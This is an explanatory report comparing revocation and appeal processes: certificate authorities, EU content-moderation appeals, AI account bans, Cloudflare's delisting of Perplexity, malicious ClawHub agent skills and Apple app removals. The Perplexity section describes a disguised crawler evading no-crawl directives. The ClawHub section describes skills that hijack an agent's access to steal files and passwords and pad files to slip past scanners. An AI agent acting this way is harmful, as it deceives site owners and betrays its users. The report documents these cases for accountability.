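It is unclear how much the order contributed to the wider delay. DigiCert mainly blamed the risk to critical services but also mentioned legal concerns. In *Lawyers, (no) Guns, and Money and the CA system* (Ladd, 2024), a discussion on Mozilla's mailing list, one participant argued that DigiCert should have revoked everyone else's certificates on time, since the order covered only one customer. Another, Mike Shaver, thought it reasonable to hold off on the rest while lawyers worked out what the order meant.

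### Whom the delay protected, and from what

The court order covered 72 certificates, fewer than one in a thousand of those affected, and delaying their revocation added almost no risk. The flaw was dangerous only if someone had obtained a certificate for another party's domain, and Alegeus had told a federal court that these certificates were its own.

The general extension was riskier because, at the original deadline, nobody had ruled out a false certificate among the other 83,195. The founder of a DNS company that DigiCert owns then looked for services an attacker could have used. He found that most did not allow the right kind of record or a long enough name. No-IP allowed both for paying users, but a search with its executives found no suspicious certificates. DigiCert concluded that there was no evidence of wrongful issuance. The investigators had an interest in that conclusion, but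 their reasoning was public, so others could check it.

The fault turned out to be much less dangerous than the deadline implied. SANS, a security training organisation, called the violation relatively minor. There was also reason to think so at the time, because DigiCert had accidentally closed the hole seven weeks earlier. Announcing it could therefore help only attackers who already held a false certificate. By contrast, anyone who gets a copy of a stolen key can start using it at once.

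Matt Palmer, a frequent critic of late revocation, rejects this case-by-case reasoning. He argued on the mailing list that whoever wants to keep a faulty certificate has to prove it is safe, just as a reckless driver can lose a licence before causing an accident. This is a sensible default when nobody has time to investigate, but it does not justify ignoring good evidence that a particular certificate is safe. DigiCert could have repeated the domain check for Alegeus's sites, with the underscore, and learned whether Alegeus controlled them. Ryan Dickson of Chrome suggested that an authority could gather such evidence in advance by checking each domain with several methods, so that a flaw in one would not force it to revoke the certificate.

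### When a short stay decides the case

The seven-day stay settled the dispute over the 24-hour deadline because Alegeus wanted only enough time to replace its certificates, and then had nothing left to litigate. DigiCert's lawyers said that a hearing is usually held ten to twenty days after a restraining order. By contrast, the government lifted the restrictions in the June 2026 export order against Anthropic before any court ruled on Legion's challenge. In both cases, the side with the advantage in the first few days got most of what it wanted.

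A judge who has to decide this quickly could at least grant a narrower stay. The Utah court could have allowed a delay only for sites that passed a new check the same day, and only until Alegeus had installed the replacement certificates. It could also have called DigiCert before deciding, since DigiCert had received notice of Alegeus's plan that morning.

*Mitigations needed for legal action imposing delayed revocation* (Palmer, 2025) contains two much harsher proposals. One was to shorten the revocation deadline so much that no customer could get to court in time. The other was for browsers to stop trusting any certificate authority that revoked late, even under a court order. This would give the authority a stronger argument against such an order or more reason to defy it. Roman Fischer of the Swiss authority SwissSign replied that it would be unethical to make people choose between breaking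 the law and losing their business.

Revoking a certificate before a court can intervene is more defensible than shutting down an AI model that way. A customer that loses a certificate can get an equivalent one from the same authority or a competitor, but a company that has built its product on a particular model may find no equivalent, so an unreviewable shutdown would harm it far more.

### Strict deadlines and real emergencies

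Browser makers worry that each exception encourages more. DigiCert had already missed a five-day deadline in May 2024, and it again cited its customers' difficulties. Chrome's staff wrote in Rowley's thread that late revocation must not become routine. The 500 requests support this concern, as does DigiCert's conclusion that any hint of flexibility will bring a flood of requests. If customers expect extra time, they have less reason to automate, and the next revocation will be just as hard.

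Customers can reply that they had to deal with someone else's mistake. Alegeus needed hundreds of clients to help replace the certificates, and its contracts generally promised them more than 24 hours' notice. heise online's *DigiCert* reports that a German telecoms company scheduled extra weekend shifts to replace several thousand certificates. Some customers mistook DigiCert's email for phishing, and others said they never received it. A hospital system that goes offline can hurt people that day, while a false certificate may never cause harm.

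Chrome told DigiCert that it had no authority to grant exceptions, but that it would not punish DigiCert for this delay alone and that DigiCert was best placed to weigh the risks. It also accepted that customers faced real difficulties affecting critical infrastructure. In effect, a certificate authority may miss the deadline in an emergency if it is willing to explain itself publicly and risk the consequences. This keeps the rule strict without requiring anyone to follow it when doing so would cause a disaster, but a cautious company cannot know beforehand whether browser makers will forgive a delay.

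DigiCert could have made better decisions if it had known before the crisis which customers ran services that people's safety depended on. One commenter suggested a standard form for requesting a delay, but DigiCert rejected the idea because offering a form would imply that delays were allowed. A register of critical services, compiled in advance and open to auditors, would partly avoid this problem because a customer could not join it after learning that its certificate would be revoked.

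### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Mozilla responded first. In *MRSP 3.0*, Wilson (2024) proposed stating explicitly that Mozilla grants no exceptions and making certificate authorities require customers, by contract, to cooperate. An authority that repeatedly delayed revocation could be removed from Firefox's list of trusted authorities. Wilson also wanted each authority to test its plans every year by revoking 30 randomly chosen certificates within five days. One authority objected that its contracts did not allow it to revoke a sound certificate as an exercise. Shaver worried that authorities would redraw the sample if it included an important customer.

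By July 2025 Mozilla required authorities to have a tested plan for mass revocation, and the CA/Browser Forum extended the requirement to all authorities that issue website certificates. According to *Ballot SC-089* (2025), 29 authorities voted in favour, none voted against and one, Entrust, abstained. Since 1 December 2025, authorities have had to declare that they maintain such a plan. The plan must specify what triggers a mass revocation, how the authority will reach its customers and how quickly each step should happen. Auditors can ask to see the plan, but the authority does not have to publish it.

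The CA/Browser Forum also voted to shorten the maximum lifetime of certificates in *Ballot SC081v3* (2025). Encryption Consulting, a vendor, gives the new limits as 200 days from March 2026, 100 days from March 2027 and eventually 47 days. Replacing certificates every few weeks will be hard to do by hand, which gives customers a reason to automate, and automation should make sudden revocations easier to handle. If a court delays a revocation, shorter lifetimes also limit the damage because the certificate will soon expire anyway.

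These changes help customers meet the deadlines but don't prevent another restraining order. Wilson acknowledged on the bug tracker that contract terms could strengthen an authority's position in court but could not stop every challenge. The CA/Browser Forum has meanwhile discussed more flexibility for some faults. A proposal in its minutes would let authorities separate minor faults from serious ones in advance by specifying which parts of their own written policies carry a different revocation deadline.

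### Entrust and the phased cut-off

Chrome moved more slowly when it stopped trusting Entrust, another large authority. It announced the decision in June 2024, about a month before DigiCert's mass revocation, and set a cut-off for that November. Entrust certificates with log receipts from before the cut-off remained valid until they expired, so websites could switch to another authority at their next renewal. The receipts also made it hard for Entrust to evade the cut-off by backdating new certificates.

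Chrome gave its reasons publicly, citing "a pattern of compliance failures, unmet improvement commitments" and a lack of measurable progress in response to public incident reports. Many of the failures were late revocations. Palmer contrasted Entrust with Let's Encrypt, which had also once missed the deadline for a large revocation. Let's Encrypt then built a system that automatically signals to customers' software when to replace a certificate. Palmer recalled Entrust offering little more than a promise to do better.

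Entrust had a chance to respond before Chrome acted, because certificate authorities report their failures on Mozilla's tracker, where anyone can question them. This can be a demanding form of prior hearing. The thread about DigiCert's late revocation ran for more than ten months and nearly a hundred comments. DigiCert twice said that the restraining order covered one certificate, and corrected the number to 72 only after a competitor challenged it.

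A stay also does less harm when the decision is less urgent. Palmer noted that a browser maker can usually wait a few weeks for a hearing before it stops trusting an authority, whereas a faulty certificate may do damage within days. In 2025, Chrome used the same kind of cut-off for two more authorities, Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary, giving about two months' notice and again leaving existing certificates valid.

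A phased cut-off works when the problem is an organisation's record and its existing products are not known to be dangerous. It would not have worked against DigiNotar's false certificates, because an attacker already held them. If an AI developer repeatedly failed to report safety incidents, a cloud host could refuse its new deployments after a certain date while current customers looked for alternatives. The host would need to act faster if any current user could turn the developer's model into a weapon.

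## Appeals against content moderation under the EU's Digital Services Act

Alegeus delayed the revocation of its certificates because its lawyers could get to court within hours. Few people would sue a social media company over a deleted post, so the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives them cheaper ways to challenge the deletion. Users appealed 165 million decisions in the law's first two years, so there is far more evidence about these appeals than about any procedure for AI systems. However, the success rates are easy to misread because they cover only contested decisions.

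### From a removed post to an outside ruling

If a platform takes down a photographer's picture for nudity, Article 17 of the DSA requires it to send the photographer a statement of reasons. The statement must identify the law or platform rule behind the removal, explain why it applies, disclose any use of automation and list the ways to challenge the decision. It must also be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances". *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) points out that the law sets no benchmark for this, so platforms largely decide for themselves how much detail to give.

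Article 24(5) also requires the platform to send the statement to a public database without undue delay. The European Commission has run this database since September 2023, as it explains in *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. The entry leaves out the picture and the photographer's identity to protect privacy. Readers mainly see what the platform did and which of seventeen categories it chose, such as "protection of minors" or "scams and/or fraud".

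Article 20 lets the photographer complain to the platform, which then reviews its own decision. Under Article 21, the photographer can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The platform pays the costs, so this is normally free for the photographer, and the body has at most 90 days to decide. The platform must engage with the body in good faith but does not have to follow its ruling, and the photographer can still go to court.

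All these steps come after the removal, so the DSA provides no prior hearing. In December 2025 a Czech photographer asked one of the outside bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, to review Facebook's removal of an artistic nude. The photographer had blurred the nipples, as Facebook's owner, Meta, required. The centre recommended restoring the picture for adults, and Meta did so in March 2026.

### How often platforms reverse themselves

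Users appealed 165 million content moderation decisions to the platforms themselves, which reversed almost 50 million (30%), according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, an analysis on a personal website, found a higher rate in more recent data. It added up the reports that very large platforms, those with at least 45 million EU users, filed for the second half of 2025. Of the 45.3 million decided complaints with disclosed outcomes, 39.1% led to a full or partial reversal. Google Search reported another 17.8 million complaints without outcomes.

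Individual platforms' rates varied widely around this average. YouTube reversed its decision in 9.6% of complaints, TikTok in 46.2% and the online shop SHEIN in 93.5%. A shop may rightly remove a listing and then restore it once the seller supplies a missing document, so these rates don't show that SHEIN makes ten times as many mistakes as YouTube.

Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) shows what share of decisions users appeal on one platform, which these totals do not. In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and other items in the EU. It received 2.25 million complaints about such removals and restored 786,034 items. Users complained about roughly 9% of removals, and about 35% of their complaints succeeded. Facebook also closed 108.7 million accounts, 97% of them automatically. Users contested 3.5% of these closures, and Facebook reversed 23% of those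 contested. The percentages are approximate because some complaints concerned decisions from earlier periods.

Internal review is fast, with a median of 0.9 hours per complaint across Facebook and Instagram, but it may not give users much chance to make their case. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* describes how the Commission preliminarily found in October 2025 that Meta's appeals on both platforms did not let users properly explain their side or supply evidence, a finding Meta disputed.

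### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts. Users appeal 20,000 of the removals, and the platform reverses 6,000 of those. Its overturn rate is 6,000 divided by 20,000, or 30%, but it has reversed 0.6% of all its removals.

Neither figure is the platform's error rate, because nobody has reviewed the other 980,000 removals. Even if every appeal reached the right result, the total number of errors depends on how many of those unreviewed removals were wrong:

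| Share of the 980,000 that were wrong | Total wrong removals | Error rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 6,000 | 0.6% |
| 5% | 55,000 | 5.5% |
| 30% | 300,000 | 30% |
| All | 986,000 | 98.6% |

The appeals are consistent with every row of the table. The overturn rate can differ from the error rate because users don't choose which removals to appeal at random. People are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case, which makes the overturn rate higher than the error rate. A spammer running thousands of fake accounts, for example, may not bother to appeal. On the other hand, many people with a good case may not notice the removal, understand the reason for it or think an appeal is worth the effort.

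Facebook users won 94% of their appeals against removals for cybersecurity violations, but only 12% of their appeals against removals for hateful conduct. Yet Facebook restored about 2.5% of all the items it had removed in each category. The overturn rates differ because users appealed about 3% of the cybersecurity removals and 21% of the hateful conduct removals, so the figures don't establish which category contained more mistakes.

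A reversal is also imperfect evidence that the original decision was wrong, because the reviewer may have received new information or may be mistaken. Meta cautions that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored". Treating the overturn rate as a target would worsen this problem, because a platform could lower the rate by rejecting more valid appeals.

Platforms could get a much better estimate by re-examining a random sample of the removals that nobody appealed. Suppose the platform draws 1,000 of its 980,000 unappealed removals, and careful reviewers find that 50 were wrong. That suggests an error rate of about 5%, or 49,000 wrong removals. Allowing for sampling error, the true number is probably between 36,000 and 62,000. Adding the 6,000 reversals brings the total to about 55,000, so appeals corrected about one error in nine.

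The reviewers should not know what the platform originally decided, since that could influence them. Mixing in posts that the platform left up would help hide the original decisions and would also reveal harmful posts that it missed. Even so, reviewers who follow the same guidelines as the original moderators may repeat their mistakes, and a small random sample may contain none of the rare decisions that matter most, such as closing a news organisation's account.

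Meta says it regularly audits random samples of decisions by its software and reviewers, so such audits are practical. But the main measure of accuracy in its August 2025 report is the share of automated removals that it later reversed, which was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined. That figure leaves out mistakes that nobody contested or noticed.

### Outside review and missing evidence

Very few users take a dispute to an outside body. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* counts 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided. Outside bodies ruled on 7,770 disputes and went against the platform in 85.5% of them. Many of the rulings against platforms came from bodies that never saw the post or account in question, so that rate doesn't show that platforms were wrong in most of these cases.

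Appeals Centre Europe handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, Threads and Pinterest. It asks the platform for the relevant material and can rule for the user by default if nothing arrives within 30 days. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) separates these default decisions from those in which the centre examined the material. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which 12,400 were eligible. Of its 10,285 decisions, 7,378 were defaults. It examined the material in the other 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. Users won 88% of all decisions, including the defaults.

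The problem was worst for suspended accounts. The figures for defaults by type of dispute are approximate:

| Subject of the dispute | Cases examined | Overturned after examination | Defaults |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Removed content | nearly 600 | 52% | about 1,200 |
| Content left up | over 2,100 | 63% | about 1,100 |
| Suspended accounts | under 150 | 35% | about 5,000 |

Meta supplied material in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. According to the centre, platforms sometimes said they could not find the content or sent only the user's profile description. Some of the difficulty may be technical. Eder, Russo and colleagues explain in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that a platform's records may sit in separate systems, which makes it hard to reconstruct why it acted. Still, a platform that cannot reconstruct why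 it closed an account has little basis for claiming that the decision was sound.

Eder and Russo work for User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, and their article includes its figures. User Rights found against the platform in 84.4% of completed cases, but in 72.1% of those it reviewed on substance. Of the cases in which it needed the platform to supply restricted content, it decided 66% on the basis of missing information, nearly always for the user. Even the rates for cases reviewed on substance do not represent ordinary moderation, because they come from a tiny group of determined complainants. Dispute bodies also collect fees from platforms, so they have some interest in attracting complaints.

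Users who win a ruling often find that the platform doesn't change its decision. User Rights calculated how often platforms ended up handling content as the body recommended, including cases where the body agreed with the platform. The rate was close to 90% for TikTok and about 13% for Meta. Users got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok and fewer than 7% against Meta's platforms. Appeals Centre Europe still lacks consistent data on compliance. Meta could reasonably hesitate to restore an account based on a default ruling, since nobody outside the company has examined the account. But users have no effective outside review if a platform can withhold the evidence and then disregard the ruling for lack of evidence.

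Some disputes end without a ruling. User Rights passes the user's explanation to the platform at the start, and in 35.8% of completed cases the platform then corrected its decision voluntarily. The rate ranged from about 2% at one platform to more than half at another. Where platforms cooperate, having someone look at the user's explanation can resolve many disputes.

Outside review is much slower than internal review, with Appeals Centre Europe taking 65 days on average. This delay may be tolerable for a holiday photo, but a post about an election could be useless by then, and a shop that sells through Instagram could lose two months of business.

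### Appeals against a refusal to act

The DSA also lets people appeal when they report a post and the platform leaves it up. They can complain to the platform and then go to an outside body, so platforms face review for moderating too little as well as too much.

In the first half of 2025, Facebook received 1.94 million complaints from people whose reports about ordinary posts and similar content it had rejected. It then removed 190,252 items, equal to about 10% of the number of complaints. People who appealed Facebook's removal of their own content had a 35% success rate. The gap may mean that Facebook is more reluctant to remove content than to restore it, or that people report many posts they merely dislike. Smaller platforms can have even lower rates. Automattic's *Report Appeals* lists 161 appeals over rejected reports on Tumblr, its blogging site, in the same period. Automattic approved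 none, rejected two and treated the other 159 as invalid.

At Appeals Centre Europe, complaints about content left up succeeded more often than complaints about removals, partly because of campaign groups. Three organisations that monitor hate speech submitted about half of the cases the centre examined, and it ruled for them 68% of the time. Another group, Vigilia Tech, submitted hundreds of disputes about racist comments on Instagram after a football match in March 2026. The centre had examined 20 of them by the time of its report and ruled against Meta every time. These groups know the rules and choose clear violations, so their success rate is a poor guide to the average post. But their cases show that platforms leave up some obvious abuse after users report it.

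The centre also found these disputes easier to examine. It can use a link to view a post that is still online, without the platform's help. Once a platform has removed a post, the reviewer usually has to get a copy from the company whose decision is in dispute.

Appeals against platforms' inaction on hate speech exposed the problem but rarely fixed it, because platforms seldom followed the rulings. The centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on cases from the three organisations and knows of only a handful that they carried out.

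### What researchers found in the public database

The DSA Transparency Database tests whether outsiders can find bad moderation decisions when companies have to publish all of them. Researchers have used it extensively, and *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) calls it revolutionary because earlier transparency reports gave only totals. But vague reasons for decisions and unreliable data limit what outsiders can learn from it.

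Kaushal and colleagues, cited by Ranucci and colleagues, estimate that more than 99.8% of statements of reasons cite the platform's own terms instead of a law. The DSA lets platforms enforce their own rules, and a single set of terms is easier to apply than the laws of 27 countries. But many statements don't identify which rule the platform applied. In earlier research that Ranucci and colleagues summarise, nearly half of the platforms studied gave no meaningful information beyond the mandatory category. In another study they cite, researchers examined 100 of TikTok's statements alongside its terms and found that both were often broad, with many amounting to catch-all phrases.

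A vague reason can make an appeal almost pointless, because the user has to guess what to answer. For example, a photographer told only that a picture "violated our terms" may not know to point out that the nipples in it are blurred, as they could if the platform had cited its rule against visible nipples.

Ranucci and colleagues argue that the database's design encourages vagueness. They used a language model to compare 447 policy documents from 31 large online services with the database's seventeen categories. The most common match was "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". This is weak evidence, because the one person who checked a sample of the model's choices often disagreed with them. The published list of categories is better evidence, because its catch-all category includes nudity, age restrictions and prohibited goods, which overlap much of what more specific categories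 cover. Since any breach of a platform's rules also violates its terms, a platform can nearly always choose the catch-all truthfully. The researchers recommend using different categories for different kinds of service and requiring platforms to give more details about the rule.

Other researchers checked whether the database is complete. From July 2025 the Commission required platforms to use a standard format for their periodic reports, with categories matched to the database's so that people could compare the two. The Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) presents this as a way to find mismatches at scale.

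In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared eight large social media platforms' own transparency reports with the DSA Transparency Database. They collected all 630 million statements that the platforms submitted to the database in the second half of 2025 and found problems at every platform. YouTube reported almost 30 million actions it had taken on its own initiative against user content for breaking its terms, but the database held about 170,000. Snapchat reported 19.8 million and had 690,000 in the database, while X reported 20.9 million and had none. Facebook's numbers were much closer, at 172 million in its report and 184 million in the database.

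The entries were also often late or implausible. Half of TikTok's statements arrived more than 17 days after the decision, and half of X's more than 30 days after. X labelled nearly all its statements as concerning synthetic media and claimed to have handled the content without automation on the day users created it, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.

*From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) found similar mismatches in Instagram's earlier data. For one reporting period, Instagram reported closing 18.0 million accounts, while the database listed 12.6 million closures. For the next, Instagram reported 18.5 million and the database listed 23.7 million. Missing entries alone cannot explain the gap, because it changed direction. The paper quotes a risk assessment in which Instagram acknowledged generating some of the data afterwards from other logs, rather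 than taking it directly from the moderation process.

None of this proves that platforms hid decisions, since they may count actions differently or assign them to different periods. Trujillo and colleagues could not determine which set of figures was right, or detect decisions missing from both. But comparing YouTube with Facebook using the database alone would be badly misleading.

Publishing every decision has therefore produced limited accountability. Researchers caught platforms contradicting themselves, but only because they had two public sources to compare. They could not check whether a particular removal was right, because the database entry does not include the post, whereas certificate logs contain the certificates themselves. A removal also takes effect even if the platform never submits a statement, while an unlogged certificate does not work. Publication has not been enough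 to correct the data either, since many of the faults that researchers identified soon after the database opened were still there two years later.

Trujillo and colleagues suggest running automated checks before platforms publish their reports and using hashes to protect the files from later changes. The checks would catch formatting errors and missing fields, but neither measure would reveal decisions that a platform had left out of its reports.

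### From millions of posts to a few AI models

Some of this evidence applies poorly to shutdowns of major AI models because such shutdowns are rare. Suppose a government issues eight shutdown orders in a year and an independent reviewer overturns three. The overturn rate is 37.5%, but with so few cases, the underlying rate at which the government makes such mistakes could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 76%. The public would therefore learn little from a published rate, but could learn a lot from a detailed account of each case. A reviewer could also examine all eight orders instead of taking a sample or waiting for appeals.

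The reasons for not appealing also differ. A major developer can afford lawyers but may prefer to negotiate, as Anthropic did over the June export order. As with content removals, the lack of an appeal doesn't prove that a shutdown decision was sound.

Platforms also have an excuse for giving brief reasons, because they make so many decisions. TikTok could not write a detailed explanation for each of the roughly 104 million uploads it removed in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today. A government agency that issues a few orders a year does not have this excuse, because it has time to explain each one. Even so, Lutnick's first letter to Anthropic gave no factual basis, so making fewer decisions does not guarantee better reasons.

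Appeals against AI shutdowns would face almost the same problem of missing evidence. A reviewer of the June order would have needed the government's risk assessment, the report on the bypass and access to the models, which were offline. If either side could withhold its part, the reviewer would be in much the same position as Appeals Centre Europe with a suspended account. Ruling by default would be more dangerous, however, because restoring a model that can write working cyberattacks might harm many people, while restoring a Facebook account that nobody has examined usually puts few at risk.

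Compliance is harder to predict. Meta and TikTok are subject to the same law, yet their compliance records differ enormously, so the effect of a non-binding ruling depends heavily on whether the decision-maker is willing to follow it. A government might find a ruling about a famous model harder to ignore than Meta finds one about a stranger's post, because journalists and legislators would be watching. But the government might also be reluctant to back down, as the Pentagon was after Hegseth's announcement.

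The DSA's figures are more relevant to AI companies' bans on individual accounts than to shutdowns of whole models. Bans are far more numerous and each affects fewer people, so a company could re-examine a random sample of them and publish a meaningful error rate.

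## Account bans, delistings and revocation records for AI agents

AI companies ban millions of accounts but publish little about how often the bans are mistaken. Stores and registries also delist apps and agents' add-ons. Agent registries revoke the credentials that agents use to deal with other systems. Engineers have designed public logs for these revocations, but most of the designs record only the registry's side.

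### What AI developers disclose about bans

Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. The earlier figures come from Anthropic's report of February 2025, its report of August 2025 and its report of January 2026:

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals as a share of bans | Overturn rate |
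|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| July–Dec 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Jan–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–Dec 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Jan–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

The percentages are approximate because Anthropic rounds its counts and some appeals may concern bans from an earlier period.

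Between the last two periods, bans rose almost eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. Less accurate detection could explain the faster rise in reversals, but so could more generous reviewers or a single fault that wrongly banned many people at once. Outsiders cannot tell which, because Anthropic doesn't break the bans down by reason. The counts may also not be comparable across years, because the two 2025 reports mention only breaches of Anthropic's usage policy, while the 2026 reports add its terms of service and its rules on supported countries. The 2026 counts may therefore combine bans for building malware with bans for using Claude from an unsupported country.

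As with content moderation, the overturn rate doesn't measure how often bans are mistaken, because it leaves out bans that nobody appealed. If only 1% of the roughly 11 million unappealed bans were mistakes, 110,000 people wrongly lost their accounts and did not appeal, more than twice as many as won an appeal. Facebook users contested about the same share of account closures in early 2025 and won 23% of the time. Anthropic may make fewer mistakes than Facebook, or it may be less willing to reverse its decisions. Anthropic also doesn't publish how long reviews take, which matters to a programmer who needs Claude for work.

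OpenAI discloses less. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives figures for government requests for user data and reports about child safety, but no worldwide figures for bans, appeals or reversals. The company also files a yearly report under the EU's Digital Services Act, with the numbers in separate spreadsheets. The *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts warnings as suspensions, so the suspension figure overstates how many people lost access.

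Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the Claude.ai features that fall under the law. Google's *EU DSA Report* covers services the EU has designated as very large platforms or search engines, and doesn't give a worldwide count of bans on AI accounts. None of these reports allows a fair comparison of the three companies.

Appeal figures can also omit mistakes that a company corrects on its own. On 5 June 2026, a fault led OpenAI to suspend some accounts. OpenAI acknowledged on its status page that the suspensions were incorrect and restored access. The incident lasted 2 hours and 42 minutes, according to Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026). The affected users did not need to win an appeal, so a count of successful appeals could leave them out.

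### Cloudflare's delisting of Perplexity

Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, keeps a list of verified bots, or automated visitors it considers well behaved. In August 2025 it delisted Perplexity, an AI search company whose software reads web pages to answer users' questions, and began blocking the company's undeclared crawling.

In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, Corral, Singhal and colleagues give Cloudflare's reasons for acting against Perplexity. Customers had complained that Perplexity could still get their content after they blocked its crawlers. Cloudflare's staff bought new domains that no search engine had indexed and used robots.txt, the standard instruction file, to tell all bots to stay away. When they asked Perplexity about the sites, it still described the content in detail. They also found a crawler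 posing as an ordinary Chrome browser, which made 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from Perplexity's declared crawler. When they ran the same test on ChatGPT, its crawler stopped.

Cloudflare's post gives much fuller reasons than Lutnick's first letter gave Anthropic. Outsiders could have repeated the domain test, at least until Perplexity changed its methods. It would have been harder to check who ran the disguised crawler, because Cloudflare identified it using machine learning and network signals that the post does not disclose. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking bots, so it had a commercial interest in the decision.

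It is less clear how Perplexity could regain its listing. Corral and colleagues list what Cloudflare expects of a good bot, such as honest identification and a separate bot for each activity, so Perplexity could work out what to change. But they don't mention an appeal, or whether Perplexity had a chance to respond before the delisting. Warning Perplexity before the tests could have spoiled them, but afterward Cloudflare could have blocked the disguised crawler at once and given Perplexity a few days to respond before delisting the company.

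### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Delays are more dangerous on ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw AI agent. Its add-ons, known as skills, are largely written instructions for the agent, and a malicious one can use the agent's access to steal files and passwords. The security company Koi Security reviewed all 2,857 skills in an audit dated 1 February 2026 and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%, according to VPNCentral's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills*. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, analysed 314 skills from one publisher who consistently used them to deliver malware.

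ClawHub then began screening skills automatically. Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five harmful skills that the marketplace had not blocked. One contained a file with 22 megabytes of padding, which made it too large for many scanners to process. The main failure was that users could still download this skill in mid-May, although researchers at another company, JFrog, had publicly identified it in March. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

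Skills that steal passwords have to be removed immediately, but some removals are more open to dispute. One of the five skills gave financial advice and directed users to products through links that earned its publisher a commission. Unit 42 considered this a threat, partly because the publisher could change the recommendations after installation. A publisher might defend it as ordinary advertising, and a reviewer could hear that argument while the skill was hidden.

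ClawHub has several procedures for correcting and appealing moderation decisions. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* explains that staff can hide a listing during review and restore it if the detection was a false positive. The owner can see diagnostics, download the scan results for a blocked version and upload a corrected one. Owners can also request a new scan, and some can appeal from the listing, according to OpenClaw's *API and trust*. Publishers whose ban prevents them from signing in have a separate appeal form. Sharing scan results helps honest publishers fix mistakes, but it also shows attackers what the scanner detected. OpenClaw's *clawhub moderation* instructs staff that lifting a ban restores the publisher's hidden skills but leaves its old access tokens revoked.

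Delisting a skill did not remove every copy. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills use external websites to hide in plain sight* found that deleted skills remained in ClawHub's public backup on GitHub, which many people were copying for their own use. Unit 42 also describes skills that set up scheduled tasks on a user's computer, which kept the attacker connected even after the user removed the skill. People who had installed a malicious skill needed a warning and instructions for cleaning their computers.

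### Apple's removals and appeals

Apple publishes yearly counts for its whole app store. In 2025 it removed 166,899 apps, received 26,305 appeals and restored 423, according to Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. That is an overturn rate of 1.6%, the same as in 2024, when Apple restored 421 apps (Komori's *App Store Transparency Report*) after 26,224 appeals (MacRumors' *Apple Shares 2024 App Store Data* (2025)).

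AppleInsider's *Millions of apps were denied by Apple in 2024 amid fraud crackdown* reports 82,509 removals in 2024. Removals roughly doubled in 2025, but the number of appeals barely changed. One likely reason is that 72,271 of the 2025 removals came from a cleanup of outdated apps, which many developers had probably abandoned. The appeal rate can therefore fall because few developers care about the removals, even if the decisions are no more accurate.

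Apple says it rejects most appeals against app removals because most of the apps were illegal or fraudulent. This is plausible, since it cited fraud for 90,608 removals, but fraud alone may not explain the low success rate. Apple also cited fraud for nearly all of the 193,035 developer accounts it closed, yet appeals against those closures succeeded about three times as often, in 499 of 10,127 cases. Because Apple reviews its own decisions, outsiders cannot tell whether its reviewers are right or merely reluctant to reverse a colleague.

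EU developers can also complain under a law on fairness to businesses that use online platforms. Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system* reports only 48 complaints in the year to July 2025, which took an average of just under four days to process.

Apple also removes apps at governments' request. In 2025 it received demands to remove 2,045 apps. Russia's demands covered 1,213 of them, up from 171 in 2024 and 12 in 2023, according to Meduza's *Apple removed 1,213 apps at Russia’s internet regulator’s request in 2025* (2026). Apple publishes a supplementary file showing which government body made each demand and the law it cited. It removes the app only in the country concerned, so users elsewhere keep access, unlike Anthropic's customers under the June export order.

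An appeal to the store does little when a government made the decision. The 39 US removals were apps from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. A US law on apps controlled by foreign adversaries barred Apple from distributing them. They returned on 13 February 2025 under a presidential executive order. A log of delistings therefore needs to identify who made the decision as well as who carried it out.

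### How a revoked credential takes effect

A registry cannot take back a certificate that an agent already holds, so it has to tell other systems to stop accepting it. When GoDaddy, a company that registers domain names, revokes an active agent in its Agent Name Service, it adds the certificate to a revocation list and flags the agent's registry entry, according to its *Revocation* documentation. A hotel's booking system might store a copy of such a list (a cache) so that it doesn't have to contact the registry for every booking.

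Suppose the hotel refreshes its copy every 300 seconds:

1. At 12:00:00, the hotel downloads the list.
2. At 12:00:01, the registry revokes an agent and publishes a new list.
3. Until 12:05:00, the hotel checks its old copy, finds no revocation and accepts the agent.
4. At 12:05:00, the hotel downloads the new list and starts rejecting the agent.

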